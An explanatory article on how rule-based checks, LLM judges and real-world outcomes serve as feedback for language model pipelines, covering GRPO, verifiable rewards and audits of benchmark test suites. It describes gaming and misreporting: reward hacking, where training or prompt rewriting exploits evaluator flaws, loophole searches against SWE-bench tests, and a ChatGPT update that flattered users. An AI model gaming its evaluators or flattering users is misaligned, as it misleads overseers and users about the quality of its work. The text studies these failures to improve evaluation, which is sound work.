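# Rule-Based Checks, LLM Judges and Real-World Outcomes as Feedback for Language Model Pipelines

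## How a pipeline uses feedback

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Few products use one on its own. A company that answers customer emails might ask the model to sort each email by topic, have an ordinary program look up the order, and then ask the model to draft a reply from both. A language model pipeline is a fixed arrangement like this one, made up of model calls, prompts (the instructions sent with each call) and ordinary programs. Researchers use several names for roughly the same thing. In *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025) list "language model pipelines", "multi-agent systems" and "language model programs", but prefer "compound AI system". Two parts of a pipeline matter most here because feedback can change them: the prompts and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets.

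Pipelines rarely work well as first written, and the tasks they handle change. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng et al., 2025) gives the example of a customer service system that encounters new products, new company policies and unfamiliar requests. A pipeline therefore needs an evaluator, which is anything that returns a verdict on its output, such as a pass or a fail, a score, a preference between two drafts, or a written comment. The verdict becomes a feedback signal only when someone uses it to change the output, the prompt or the model.

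There are three types of evaluator. A rule-based check is a fixed program, such as one that searches the reply for the right order number. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to score, compare or comment on outputs, for instance by assessing whether the reply answers the customer's question. A real-world outcome is an event that follows from using the output, such as the customer reopening the ticket.

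### Four uses of a verdict

In best-of-n sampling, the simplest use of feedback, the pipeline writes n drafts, an evaluator scores each one, and the pipeline returns the draft with the highest score. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured how much this can improve results. A small model answered 512 grade-school maths problems 32 times each. A single answer was right about 21% of the time, but 77% of the problems had at least one right answer among the 32. A perfect evaluator therefore reached 77%, the highest score possible, because choosing among drafts can't produce anything better than the best one.

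Sending a draft back for revision can. The evaluator comments, the model rewrites, and the loop may run several times. In *Self-Refine* (2023) a single model wrote the draft, criticised it and revised it, and performance across seven tasks rose by about 20 percentage points on average. Comments from outside the model add something further. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers. One such error removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every account instead of the inactive ones. A large model that had only a request to improve the answer repaired 86.3% of the planted errors; with simulated user feedback it repaired 95.6%. For a much smaller model the figures were 42.7% and 77.9%. (An LLM judge did the counting, though it agreed well with human annotators on these planted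 errors.)

The third use is rewriting the prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this automatically. It runs the pipeline on a small batch of tasks and collects the scores, along with any text the evaluator produces, such as error messages. A language model then reads the current prompt, the record of the run and the feedback, and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the batch, it joins a pool of candidates for further rewriting. The model's weights stay fixed. One of the paper's pipelines answers questions that need two rounds of document search, and its prompt for the second search began as a single line asking for a query. The rewritten prompt is a page long. It explains, among other things, that if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the next query should name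 the region.

The fourth use is updating the model's weights, which, like rewriting the prompt, affects later outputs. A bad prompt or weight update can therefore affect every email afterwards, whereas a bad choice among drafts spoils only one.

### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward attempts more likely and low-reward attempts less likely. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. This kind of training requires a way to score the policy's answers, but it doesn't require good answers for the policy to copy.

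Verma (2026) points out in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a score of 0.7 may be good for a hard question but poor for an easy one, so training needs a baseline to determine whether to encourage an answer. This baseline usually came from a second neural network, about as large as the model being trained, that predicted the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed the second network. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

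Suppose the group has G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i, which sets the direction and strength of the push it receives, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their average.

If four answers to a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The training program raises the probability of the text in the first and fourth answers and lowers it for the second and third. A cap limits how far each update can move the relative probability of a fragment, typically to about 20% according to Verma. Because all four answers are to the same question, its difficulty has little effect on the comparison.

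If all four answers score 1, or all four score 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) This is common in practice. With one prompt, Hou's small model solved only 0.08% of the problems, so a group of eight answers was entirely wrong 99.4% of the time and the model had almost nothing to learn from. With the same evaluator, putting three worked examples in the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups then had both correct and incorrect answers, which made them useful for training.

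Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from an automatic check of correctness. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open models, introduced the term. Earlier practice used a reward model, which is trained on past labels or outcomes to predict the score a new output would get. *Tulu 3* replaced this model with a checking function. RLVR is often used with GRPO, an algorithm for updating a model based on rewards, but neither requires the other. *Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, and GRPO works just as well on scores from an LLM judge.

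The Chinese company DeepSeek popularized the combination with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first-stage model sampled 16 answers to each question, and fixed rules rewarded each answer for being correct and for following the required format. During training, the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Proxies, errors and reward hacking

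Most evaluators measure a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the actual goal. For example, a call centre manager wants callers to get their problems solved, but that is hard to count, so the manager counts calls closed per hour. An order number in a reply and a judge's score of 9 out of 10 are both proxies for a helpful reply.

Evaluators can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a bad output that the evaluator accepts, as when a spell-checker passes "I'll meat you at noon". A false negative is a good output that it rejects, as when the spell-checker underlines a correctly spelled surname. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, define the false positive rate as the share of incorrect outputs that the evaluator accepts and the false negative rate as the share of correct outputs that it rejects, so the two rates have different denominators. They add that what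 counts as an error depends on what the designer intended. For example, accepting a right answer that rests on faulty reasoning is a false positive only if the reasoning matters too.

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, or at its expense. In the call centre, an employee does this by hanging up on difficult callers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The arithmetic of GRPO is enough to produce reward hacking without any intent.

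### How an error becomes a direction

Suppose an evaluator wrongly accepts one in every hundred bad drafts. If someone uses it once, to report on a finished batch of emails, the report slightly overstates their quality and the emails stay the same. But any procedure that searches for high scores will find outputs that the evaluator overrates as well as good ones, because both score high.

When a pipeline picks the highest-scoring of several drafts, it may pick one that the evaluator badly overrated, and this becomes more likely as the number of drafts grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins, and that estimate is usually too high.

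How much harm false positives do depends on the number of drafts and the difficulty of the task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that when an evaluator accepts or rejects drafts, false positives can lower the chance of ending up with a correct draft by at most the number of drafts times the false positive rate. With four drafts and a rate of 1%, the loss is at most four percentage points compared with an evaluator that makes no false positives. With a hundred drafts, the limit is 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. On a hard question, only one draft in a thousand might be right. If an evaluator accepts every right draft and 1% of the wrong ones, then out of 100,000 drafts it accepts 100 that are right and 999 that are wrong. About nine in ten accepted drafts are wrong, and writing more drafts does not improve the ratio.

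Training also compounds the error. If all four answers in the earlier group were wrong, but the evaluator accepted the first because it opened with a confident phrase, the scores would be 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, giving an advantage of about +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The false positive would get a larger advantage than either correct answer did in the earlier example, because it is the only accepted answer in its group. Training would then make the confident phrase a little more common. In the next round, more answers would contain it, the evaluator would accept those too, and training would reinforce the phrase again. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the evaluator accepts.

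Training reinforces an evaluator's error only if the error is tied to something the policy can repeat. If the evaluator errs at random, the undeserved reward goes to different kinds of answers each time, and its effects mostly cancel over many groups. For example, if the evaluator reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, a correct answer still earns more on average (0.9) than a wrong one (0.1).

Hou tested this difference directly, using the same faulty evaluators for choosing and for training. Training with an accurate check raised the model's accuracy on held-out problems from 18.3% to 44.4%. When 10% of the verdicts were reversed at random, two training runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, so there was no measurable loss. Hou then replaced the check with one that looked only at whether the answer had the right format. After training with this check, the model used the right format 97% of the time,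 but its accuracy was only 26.0% and 22.5% in the two runs. Accuracy still rose a little, so training on the wrong target did no damage here, but it mostly taught the model the format. The runs were short, with two per condition on a very small model, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight.

Random errors did far more harm when the feedback was used to choose among 32 drafts. Reversing 10% of the verdicts cut accuracy from 77% to 53%, because the pipeline keeps a single draft and has no later rounds in which the errors could average out. Choosing by the format check gave 21% accuracy, the same as picking a draft at random.

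Revision and prompt rewriting can also raise scores without improving the output, even though neither changes the model's weights. If the email company's check accepts any reply containing the word "refund", a model that rewrites prompts based on the scores may well detect the pattern and add an instruction to mention refunds. The new prompt scores higher, so the rewriting program keeps it, and replies to customers who asked about delivery times then mention refunds as well.

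## What separates the three types of evaluator

The three types of evaluator differ in what produces the verdict. A rule-based check applies a fixed computation to the text, an LLM judge runs a trained model on it, and a real-world outcome is an event that can happen only if someone uses the text.

Most evaluators can be classified by what their verdict depends on. If the verdict depends on somebody using the output for its real purpose, it is a real-world outcome. Otherwise, the evaluator is an LLM judge if a model has to run to produce the verdict, and a rule-based check if not. Who built the evaluator and what records the result don't affect its type. For example, a program that counts reopened tickets reports an outcome, because the count depends on what customers do.

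### One refund reply, three verdicts

Suppose a customer sends back headphones that cost £42.50 and asks for a refund. The shop's policy is to refund the original card within ten working days. The pipeline drafts a short reply saying that the shop has refunded £42.50 and that the money will arrive within three working days.

A program counts the words, finds the amount and compares it with the order record. The draft passes on both length and amount. The check takes a fraction of a second and would give the same result if run again.

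An LLM judge gets the policy and the draft reply, and is asked whether the reply explains the policy correctly. It should fail the draft, because one says three days and the other says ten. But it might miss the mistake, or catch it on one run and miss it on the next.

To measure the outcome, the shop has to send the reply and wait up to seven days to see whether the customer reopens the ticket. On the fifth day, the customer checks their bank account, finds nothing and writes back.

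The program made no error here, since the amount was right and it wasn't written to check the delivery time. The outcome did reveal the problem, but only after the customer had suffered from it. A reopened ticket also doesn't show why the customer wrote back, which might have been about a different order.

The real-world outcome is also available only for the draft that is sent. If the pipeline writes four drafts, the rule-based check and the LLM judge can score all four before one goes to the customer, but nobody learns what would have happened with the other three.

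### Hard cases

A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. Even if a language model wrote the test, it is a rule-based check, because running it involves no model. But the test still contains any misunderstandings the model had when writing it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, had AI coding systems write tests for 619 software problems and ran the tests on 82,579 attempted fixes. The top-ranked system's tests rejected 88.57% of the wrong fixes but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones.

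Lu and colleagues describe two faults behind such results. "Solution bias" means rejecting a correct fix because it works differently from the one the test writer had in mind, and "weak specification" means failing to check something the fix must do. One test, for a setting that lists a web server's network addresses, disagreed with the official tests both ways. It ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and it demanded an error message for an empty list, which they don't require. (The original bug report mentions neither point, so the official tests are not beyond dispute either.)

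If a model reads each new piece of code and writes new tests for it, the evaluator is an LLM judge, even though it runs code, because every verdict depends on model inference.

Running code in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where faulty code can do no damage, is a rule-based check. It can look like real use because the code actually runs, but nobody depends on the result. If a shop installs the same code and its checkout page crashes on a busy Friday, the crash is a real-world outcome.

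Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step of a proof. This check is rule-based and about as reliable as checks get. However, it covers only the formal statement. A person or a language model must first translate that statement from ordinary mathematical language, and the kernel does not check whether the translation is accurate.

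*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how a formal translation can go wrong, using the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One plausible translation leaves out the condition that the set must contain at least one point. The statement is then false, and no proof of it can pass. Another swaps "there is" and "for every", which leaves only the trivial claim that for every point, some point (such as itself) has a value at least as high. A proof of that claim passes without establishing the theorem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and found 398 faults that a program could prove. Some defects raised the scores of AI provers and others lowered them.

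If the translation happened once, before any proofs came in, the check is like the unit tests, which are rule-based but may have a model's mistakes built in. If a model translates each answer as it arrives, every verdict requires inference, so the system belongs with the LLM judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a system of this second kind in which 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct, well below what a reader would expect from the phrase "formally proved".

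*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a reward model fitted to click data. Facebook advertisers often run several texts with the same picture and target audience. The researchers paired up such texts, marked the one in each pair that a larger share of viewers had clicked on, and trained the reward model on the pairs. That model then scored new ads while another model was learning to write them.

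The evaluator scored the new ads before anyone had seen them, so its score was a prediction of clicks. That puts it with the LLM judges, even though it was trained on outcomes. Actual clicks were measured later in an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares the results. Over ten weeks and 34,849 advertisers, the new ad-writing model raised the click rate by 6.7% compared with a model that had only learned to imitate good ads.

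A reward model can predict users' reactions accurately. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a reward model trained on users' "Love" reactions predicted how often each of ten model updates would earn them, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rates. But a policy trained on new predictions may write text unlike anything in the old data, and the predictions may be less accurate for that text.

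A click on a **thumbs-up button** is an outcome, since the person clicking is using the reply, but it records their opinion at the moment of reading. The headphone customer could easily have clicked thumbs-up on Monday, pleased to read about the three working days, and reopened the ticket on Friday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, along with several other changes. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company thinks the ratings probably contributed, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

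**Paid human raters** don't fit any of the three types. A rater reads the draft and forms an opinion, much as an LLM judge would, but is a person rather than a model. The rater's verdict isn't a real-world outcome either, because the rater isn't the customer waiting for a refund. It is best to treat human review as a fourth source of feedback, which developers commonly use to check how good an LLM judge's scores are.

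A support worker who corrects the draft before sending it, however, is using the text, so the correction counts as an outcome. This distinction mattered in the ChatGPT episode, when some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the new model felt slightly off, but the A/B test suggested that users liked it. OpenAI went with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

Developers often have a language model play the customer. If the model rates the service, it is an LLM judge. If it only keeps the conversation going and a program then inspects the order database, the evaluation is a rule-based check, even though a model wrote half of the conversation. Neither kind of feedback is a real-world outcome, because the customer is simulated.

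*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 airline and retail service tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than the people, gave more of their information up front and rarely pushed back when the service made a mistake. They also rated the service more highly, and one of them, GPT-5.1, overrated it by 18% of the scale. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing one simulating model with another changed the measured success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

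Checking the simulators doesn't reliably solve this. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) biased a simulated user towards one service system over its rivals. The bias changed the rankings, but none of the four existing test suites for simulators detected it. The 451 people in Zhou and colleagues' study were paid to act out written instructions, which makes them raters by the definitions above. The study therefore compares simulated customers with people playing customers, and real customers may differ from both.

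### Other ways to sort evaluators

Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, divides evaluators into code-based, model-based and human. This division is useful for planning a budget. Code-based checks are fast, cheap and repeatable. Models can evaluate open-ended text, but they cost more, and someone has to compare their scores with human ones. Human verdicts are the most trusted, but they are slow and expensive to get. The guide's division also gives human review its own category, which the division into rule-based checks, LLM judges and real-world outcomes does not.

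This division makes it harder to tell whether anyone used the output. The guide puts A/B testing under human evaluators, next to expert review, although users in an A/B test mostly don't know they are evaluating anything. It puts "outcome verification" under code, using "outcome" to mean the final state of the test environment. In the guide's sample refund task, a program confirms that the database lists the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed. This is a rule-based check, since there is no customer who could reopen the ticket. Zhou and colleagues found that the results of a similar database check had little relation to how people rated the service.

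The guide mainly covers tests run before release, without real users, so a separate category for real-world outcomes would add little. But its broader discussion of how to understand a system's performance lists production monitoring, user feedback and A/B tests separately from automated tests.

OpenAI's documentation page *Graders* groups graders by what a developer has to set up. A string check tests whether the output equals or contains a given text. A text-similarity grader measures how close the output is to a reference answer. A model grader sends the output to a language model with instructions for scoring it, and a Python grader runs code the developer supplies. Another type combines several of these into one score.

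These categories help a developer find the right tool, but they don't separate computation from inference. Most of the text-similarity options are fixed formulas, such as BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that two texts share. But cosine similarity first uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers. A developer could therefore move from a rule-based check to a model's inference by changing a single setting. The list has no category for human review or real-world outcomes.

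OpenAI is also retiring its evaluation platform and graders, which were due to shut down on November 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The company directs users to another tool, Promptfoo. The remaining customers for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can't start new jobs after January 6, 2027.

Research on training often leaves outcomes out as well. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) divides evaluators into two classes, learned evaluators and programmatic verifiers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) has three, because it separates trained reward models from LLM judges. That separation is useful because a developer can change a judge's standard by editing its prompt, but has to collect new data and retrain to change a reward model's. Outcomes are probably missing because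 a training run needs scores for thousands of new outputs right away, and an outcome such as a customer reopening a ticket takes days.

### Whether the type predicts the error

It is tempting to think that the type of an evaluator reveals which mistakes to expect from it. The argument goes like this:

1. Each type produces its verdict in its own way. A program compares the text with patterns that someone fixed in advance, a judge responds to how the text reads, and an outcome depends on what people do.
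2. The way an evaluator produces its verdict determines what it gets wrong. A program rejects good answers in a form that its programmer didn't foresee. A judge accepts bad answers that read well. An outcome errs in both directions, because people also act for reasons that have nothing to do with the text.
3. This holds whatever the evaluator checks and whoever built it.
4. Programs therefore produce mostly false negatives, judges mostly false positives, and outcomes mostly noise.

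The design of *SearchArt* (2026), a method for training a model to answer questions by searching, follows something like the first two premises. It treats rules as precise but limited to what someone can write down, and judges as better with paraphrases and other languages but less stable. The training program therefore tries the rules first and calls a judge only when they are inconclusive. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that goes further and presents automatic checks as nearly eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

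In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker for maths answers accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones, while an LLM judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

The problem is premise 3. Suppose two programmers at the shop each write a check that the refund reply gives the right amount. One requires the exact text "£42.50", so it rejects a good reply that says "42.50 pounds". The other accepts any reply containing 42.50, including one that says the shop can't refund the £42.50. Both are rule-based checks of the same fact, but the first rejects a good reply and the second accepts a bad one.

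In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi also concluded from 58 studies that the direction of an evaluator's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its type. Programs that match answers do err mostly by rejecting correct ones. But a program that graded logic problems only on the predicted labels accepted models that had listed the labels without working out the rule behind them. And one reward model was too strict, accepting 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones, the reverse of what the argument predicts.

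Unit tests show the influence of both the builder and the subject. The tests written by Lu and colleagues' top-ranked system, GPT-5.6-sol, leaned heavily towards rejection, while Claude Opus 4.8's tests for the same problems were nearly balanced, accepting 76.47% of correct fixes and rejecting 74.12% of wrong ones. Results also varied by subject, with GPT-5.6-sol's tests accepting 79.19% of correct fixes for problems from one source and 34.26% for problems from another. The sources differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the reason.

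Human-written tests also err in both directions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model look for loopholes in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. For 22.4% of the 49 problems examined, the tests accepted a fix that behaved differently from the reference solution. Rajan also cites an audit of 138 hard problems from the same set, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to close the loopholes, 61.9% of the new tests failed on the reference solution, so they would have rejected a correct fix.

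A developer who knows only that an evaluator is a program or a judge therefore can't tell whether it will more often accept bad outputs or reject good ones, and has to measure both error rates on the pipeline's own outputs. Knowing the type is more useful for predicting practical matters, such as whether the verdict is repeatable and whether it can arrive before the reply is sent. The survey can't be used to test the claim that outcomes are mostly noise, because it covers only rewards that a program or a model computes.

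## Rule-based checks: what they test and where they err

A rule-based check replaces a question about quality with one that a program can answer. For example, a program can check whether the amount in a refund reply matches the order record, but not whether the reply is helpful. The check is more useful when the two questions match closely. They match closely for a maths problem with a single numerical answer, but only loosely for most customer emails.

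Rule-based checks are fast and cost almost nothing to run. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, collected 307,420 verdicts from maths checkers on five machines with ordinary processors, without the specialised chips that language models usually need. The checks also give the same verdict every time, as long as the surrounding software doesn't change. Xin had to keep one component at a fixed version because other versions behave differently. A developer who disagrees with a verdict can read the code, find the rule responsible and change it.

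*AutoVerifier* (2026) describes libraries of answer-checking rules as procedures that anyone can inspect but that people have to extend by hand to cover more cases.

### Format and constraint checks

Suppose the shop's pipeline also tells the payment system to send the refund, using an instruction in JSON, a standard format for structured data. To pass a format check, the instruction must be valid JSON and contain the required fields, here an order number and an amount, and the amount must be a positive number. Passing means only that the payment system can read the instruction, so a refund of £425.00 for the £42.50 headphones would pass.

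Developers also use such checks to train models to follow instructions. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the 29 types of constraint in its training set. One requires every sentence to begin with a given word, and another requires the model to repeat the user's request without answering it. A program can check exactly whether a response meets either constraint, but a response can meet them without being true or useful. Hou's format check, which mostly taught a model the format, had the same limitation.

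Even simple checks can contain bugs that reward bad outputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a maths checker that treats the first number in a response as the final answer. The paper proposes running the same outputs through the suspect checker and a stricter version, and recording where they disagree. A developer can do this before training starts, when a bug is still easy to fix.

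### Matching an answer to a reference

Answer matching works for questions with a short, known answer. Suppose the reference answer to a probability question is "1/2" and the model's solution ends with "The probability is 0.5." The checker then takes three steps:

1. It extracts the final answer, usually by finding a marker that the prompt asked for, such as a box around the answer. Here it gets "0.5." with the full stop.
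2. It normalises the answer, which means removing differences in notation that don't affect the value, such as spaces, dollar signs and the full stop. This leaves "0.5".
3. It compares the result with the reference.

The verdict depends on how the checker compares the answers. If it compares the text, it rejects the answer because "0.5" and "1/2" are different strings. If it compares the values, it divides 1 by 2, gets 0.5 and accepts. A symbolic comparison uses algebra software to test whether the difference between two expressions is zero. It also accepts the answer, and it can handle answers with variables, such as x(x + 1) and x² + x. If the normalising step leaves the full stop in place, a comparison of values may fail because "0.5." isn't a valid number.

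Xin measured how often rule-based checkers reject correct maths answers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their value, so that any rejection is an error and nobody has to judge the cases by hand. Four configurations of common checkers accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. The two lowest figures came from the same software library with different settings, and those two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. A model's published maths score therefore depends partly on the checker's settings, which, according to Xin, papers almost never report.

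Two of the four configurations rejected 25.4% and 19.1% of the rewrites that swapped a fraction for a decimal or the reverse. Most errors, though, were more trivial. In the library's default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. It accepted an expression but rejected the same expression with a full stop after it. The configuration that scored 87.3% crashed or otherwise gave no verdict on the remaining 12.7%. It never rejected a correct answer, so it needs a different fix.

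Xin's rewriting program added stray line breaks more often than models do, so these percentages don't measure how many real answers a checker would reject. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on answers written by models, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard after comparing 1,000 of them with human ones. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers accepted only about 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set of problems. On general science questions the figure fell below 60%. One difficulty is units, since a checker may not recognise "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as equal.

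Huang and colleagues also found that checkers wrongly rejected more answers from stronger models. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers the checkers often misjudge. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the reference answer is a list of ten whole numbers. The model gave the same ten numbers in two groups of five, each in its own box, and two of the three rule-based checkers rejected the answer.

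Rules can miss a much larger share of correct answers. In *StudyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn Olympiad skills from textbooks, rules accepted 739 answers from a small model, and a language model giving a second opinion accepted another 1,753. If the language model was right, the rules had accepted only 29.65% of the correct answers. *StudyBench* still uses the rules alone as the training reward, because the answers they accept are almost certainly correct.

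That isn't true of every answer checker. One of Xin's four configurations treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one ten-thousandth of the reference:

$$|\text{answer} - \text{reference}| \le 0.0001 \times |\text{reference}|$$

A tolerance like this is meant to allow for rounding. For a reference of 5,000, the permitted difference is 0.5, so the checker rejects 5,001. For a reference of 10,000, the permitted difference is 1, so it accepts 10,001. In the audit, this configuration rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. Its overall error rate on these answers was 16.0%, but the errors were completely predictable from the size of the reference, and predictable errors are the kind that training can reinforce.

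Designers can avoid many matching errors by choosing questions to suit the checker. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that FrontierMath, a very hard problem set, includes only problems whose answers are numbers or other objects that a particular algebra program can represent. This restriction excludes whole areas of mathematics and any question that asks for an explanation or a proof.

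### Running code against tests

SWE-bench, the source of SWE-bench Verified, uses unit tests to check fixes to real software. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, each problem comes from a bug report that the developers of an open-source project have already resolved. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the developers' fix, but doesn't see the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and are run again to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model's fix counts as correct only if every test passes.

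Tests cover only a sample of what the code can do. If the shop's refund program is tested only on discounts of 10% and 20%, a version that miscalculates a 15% discount can pass. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded the tests for a popular set of programming exercises 80-fold, after which models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%.

Tests can also reject code that works. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the version of the collection that experts had already screened for faults. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One problem is to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears only in the original developers' fix, so a working solution that uses a different name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the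 tests checked functionality that the description didn't include. One description covers a single fault in a routine for finding roots, but the original fix repaired three faults and the tests check all three. Together with a few miscellaneous cases, these two groups make up the 59.4% that Rajan cites.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model didn't consistently solve them in 64 attempts, and problems with unfair tests are likely to be in such a group. The 59.4% therefore doesn't apply to the whole collection. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the rest.

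OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new collection's tasks were also broken. Human engineers marked 249 of the 731 tasks as broken, while AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes through, which the engineers found in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. According to OpenAI, many of the faults arose because the original developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, often after long discussions that the problem description leaves out.

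Rajan's estimate that 22.4% of SWE-bench Verified problems have loopholes came from a search by Claude Sonnet 4. (Gupta and Joshi list 28.5%, from an earlier version of the audit. Rajan lowered the figure after finding that three of the problems had accepted only the correct fix.) When Rajan repeated the search with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share rose to 57.8%. Both models saw part of the reference fix. Without it, the newer model found loopholes in 32.0% of the problems. The tests were the same throughout, so the share depends on the search as well as on the tests.

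Models that are simply trying to fix a bug produce fewer wrong fixes that pass. Rajan examined 873 fixes that developers used to train a coding model, all of which passed their tests and differed from the reference code. A language model reviewing the evidence judged 6.9% of them wrong. Other reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, but all the reviewers were models. Among 1,344 passing fixes on the leaderboard of a separate collection, DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong ones, though stricter probing might find more. These numbers are much lower than 57.8%, but the wrong ones in the training data are still a concern because the model learned from them as if they were correct.

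Repairing a test suite is difficult. Rajan found that 61.9% of model-written repair tests failed on the correct fix. Rajan also asked an LLM judge which of eight faulty problems the new tests had repaired. The judge reported seven, but running the tests confirmed only one. The work is also slow for people. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 still found loopholes in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

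Some suites do resist attempts to cheat them. Terminal-Bench-Science grades scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. An AI agent given an hour per task and told to find a way past the grader found none on the 61 tasks it finished. But when Rajan corrupted the reference results directly, 5 of 40 graders accepted wrong output. One of them checked only each table's row count and smallest value.

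### Checking a formal proof

A proof checked by Lean's kernel covers every case in the formal statement, whereas a test suite tries a sample of inputs. If the shop could formally define a correct refund, a proof that the refund program meets that definition would cover the 15% discount and every other discount.

But a small slip in translation can change what the statement means, as with the theorem about continuous functions, and Lean's arithmetic conventions make such slips easier. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if the translator has declared them as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). A translator who uses natural numbers where the original problem needs negative ones may state a different theorem, and Lean will raise no error.

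Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to search for such slips and got 4,833 warnings from about 10,000 problems. Most warnings mark only a possible fault, and the total counts several versions of the same collections separately, so it isn't an error rate. The 398 faults that a program could prove are firmer evidence. The researchers also corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Statements that are too weak raise pass rates instead, and the rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a corrected version of one collection.

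The software around the kernel can also fail. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let some proofs appear successful when the kernel had not properly checked them. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and the Lean community has released a separate program that applies stricter checks to finished proofs.

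### Whether a program can be gamed

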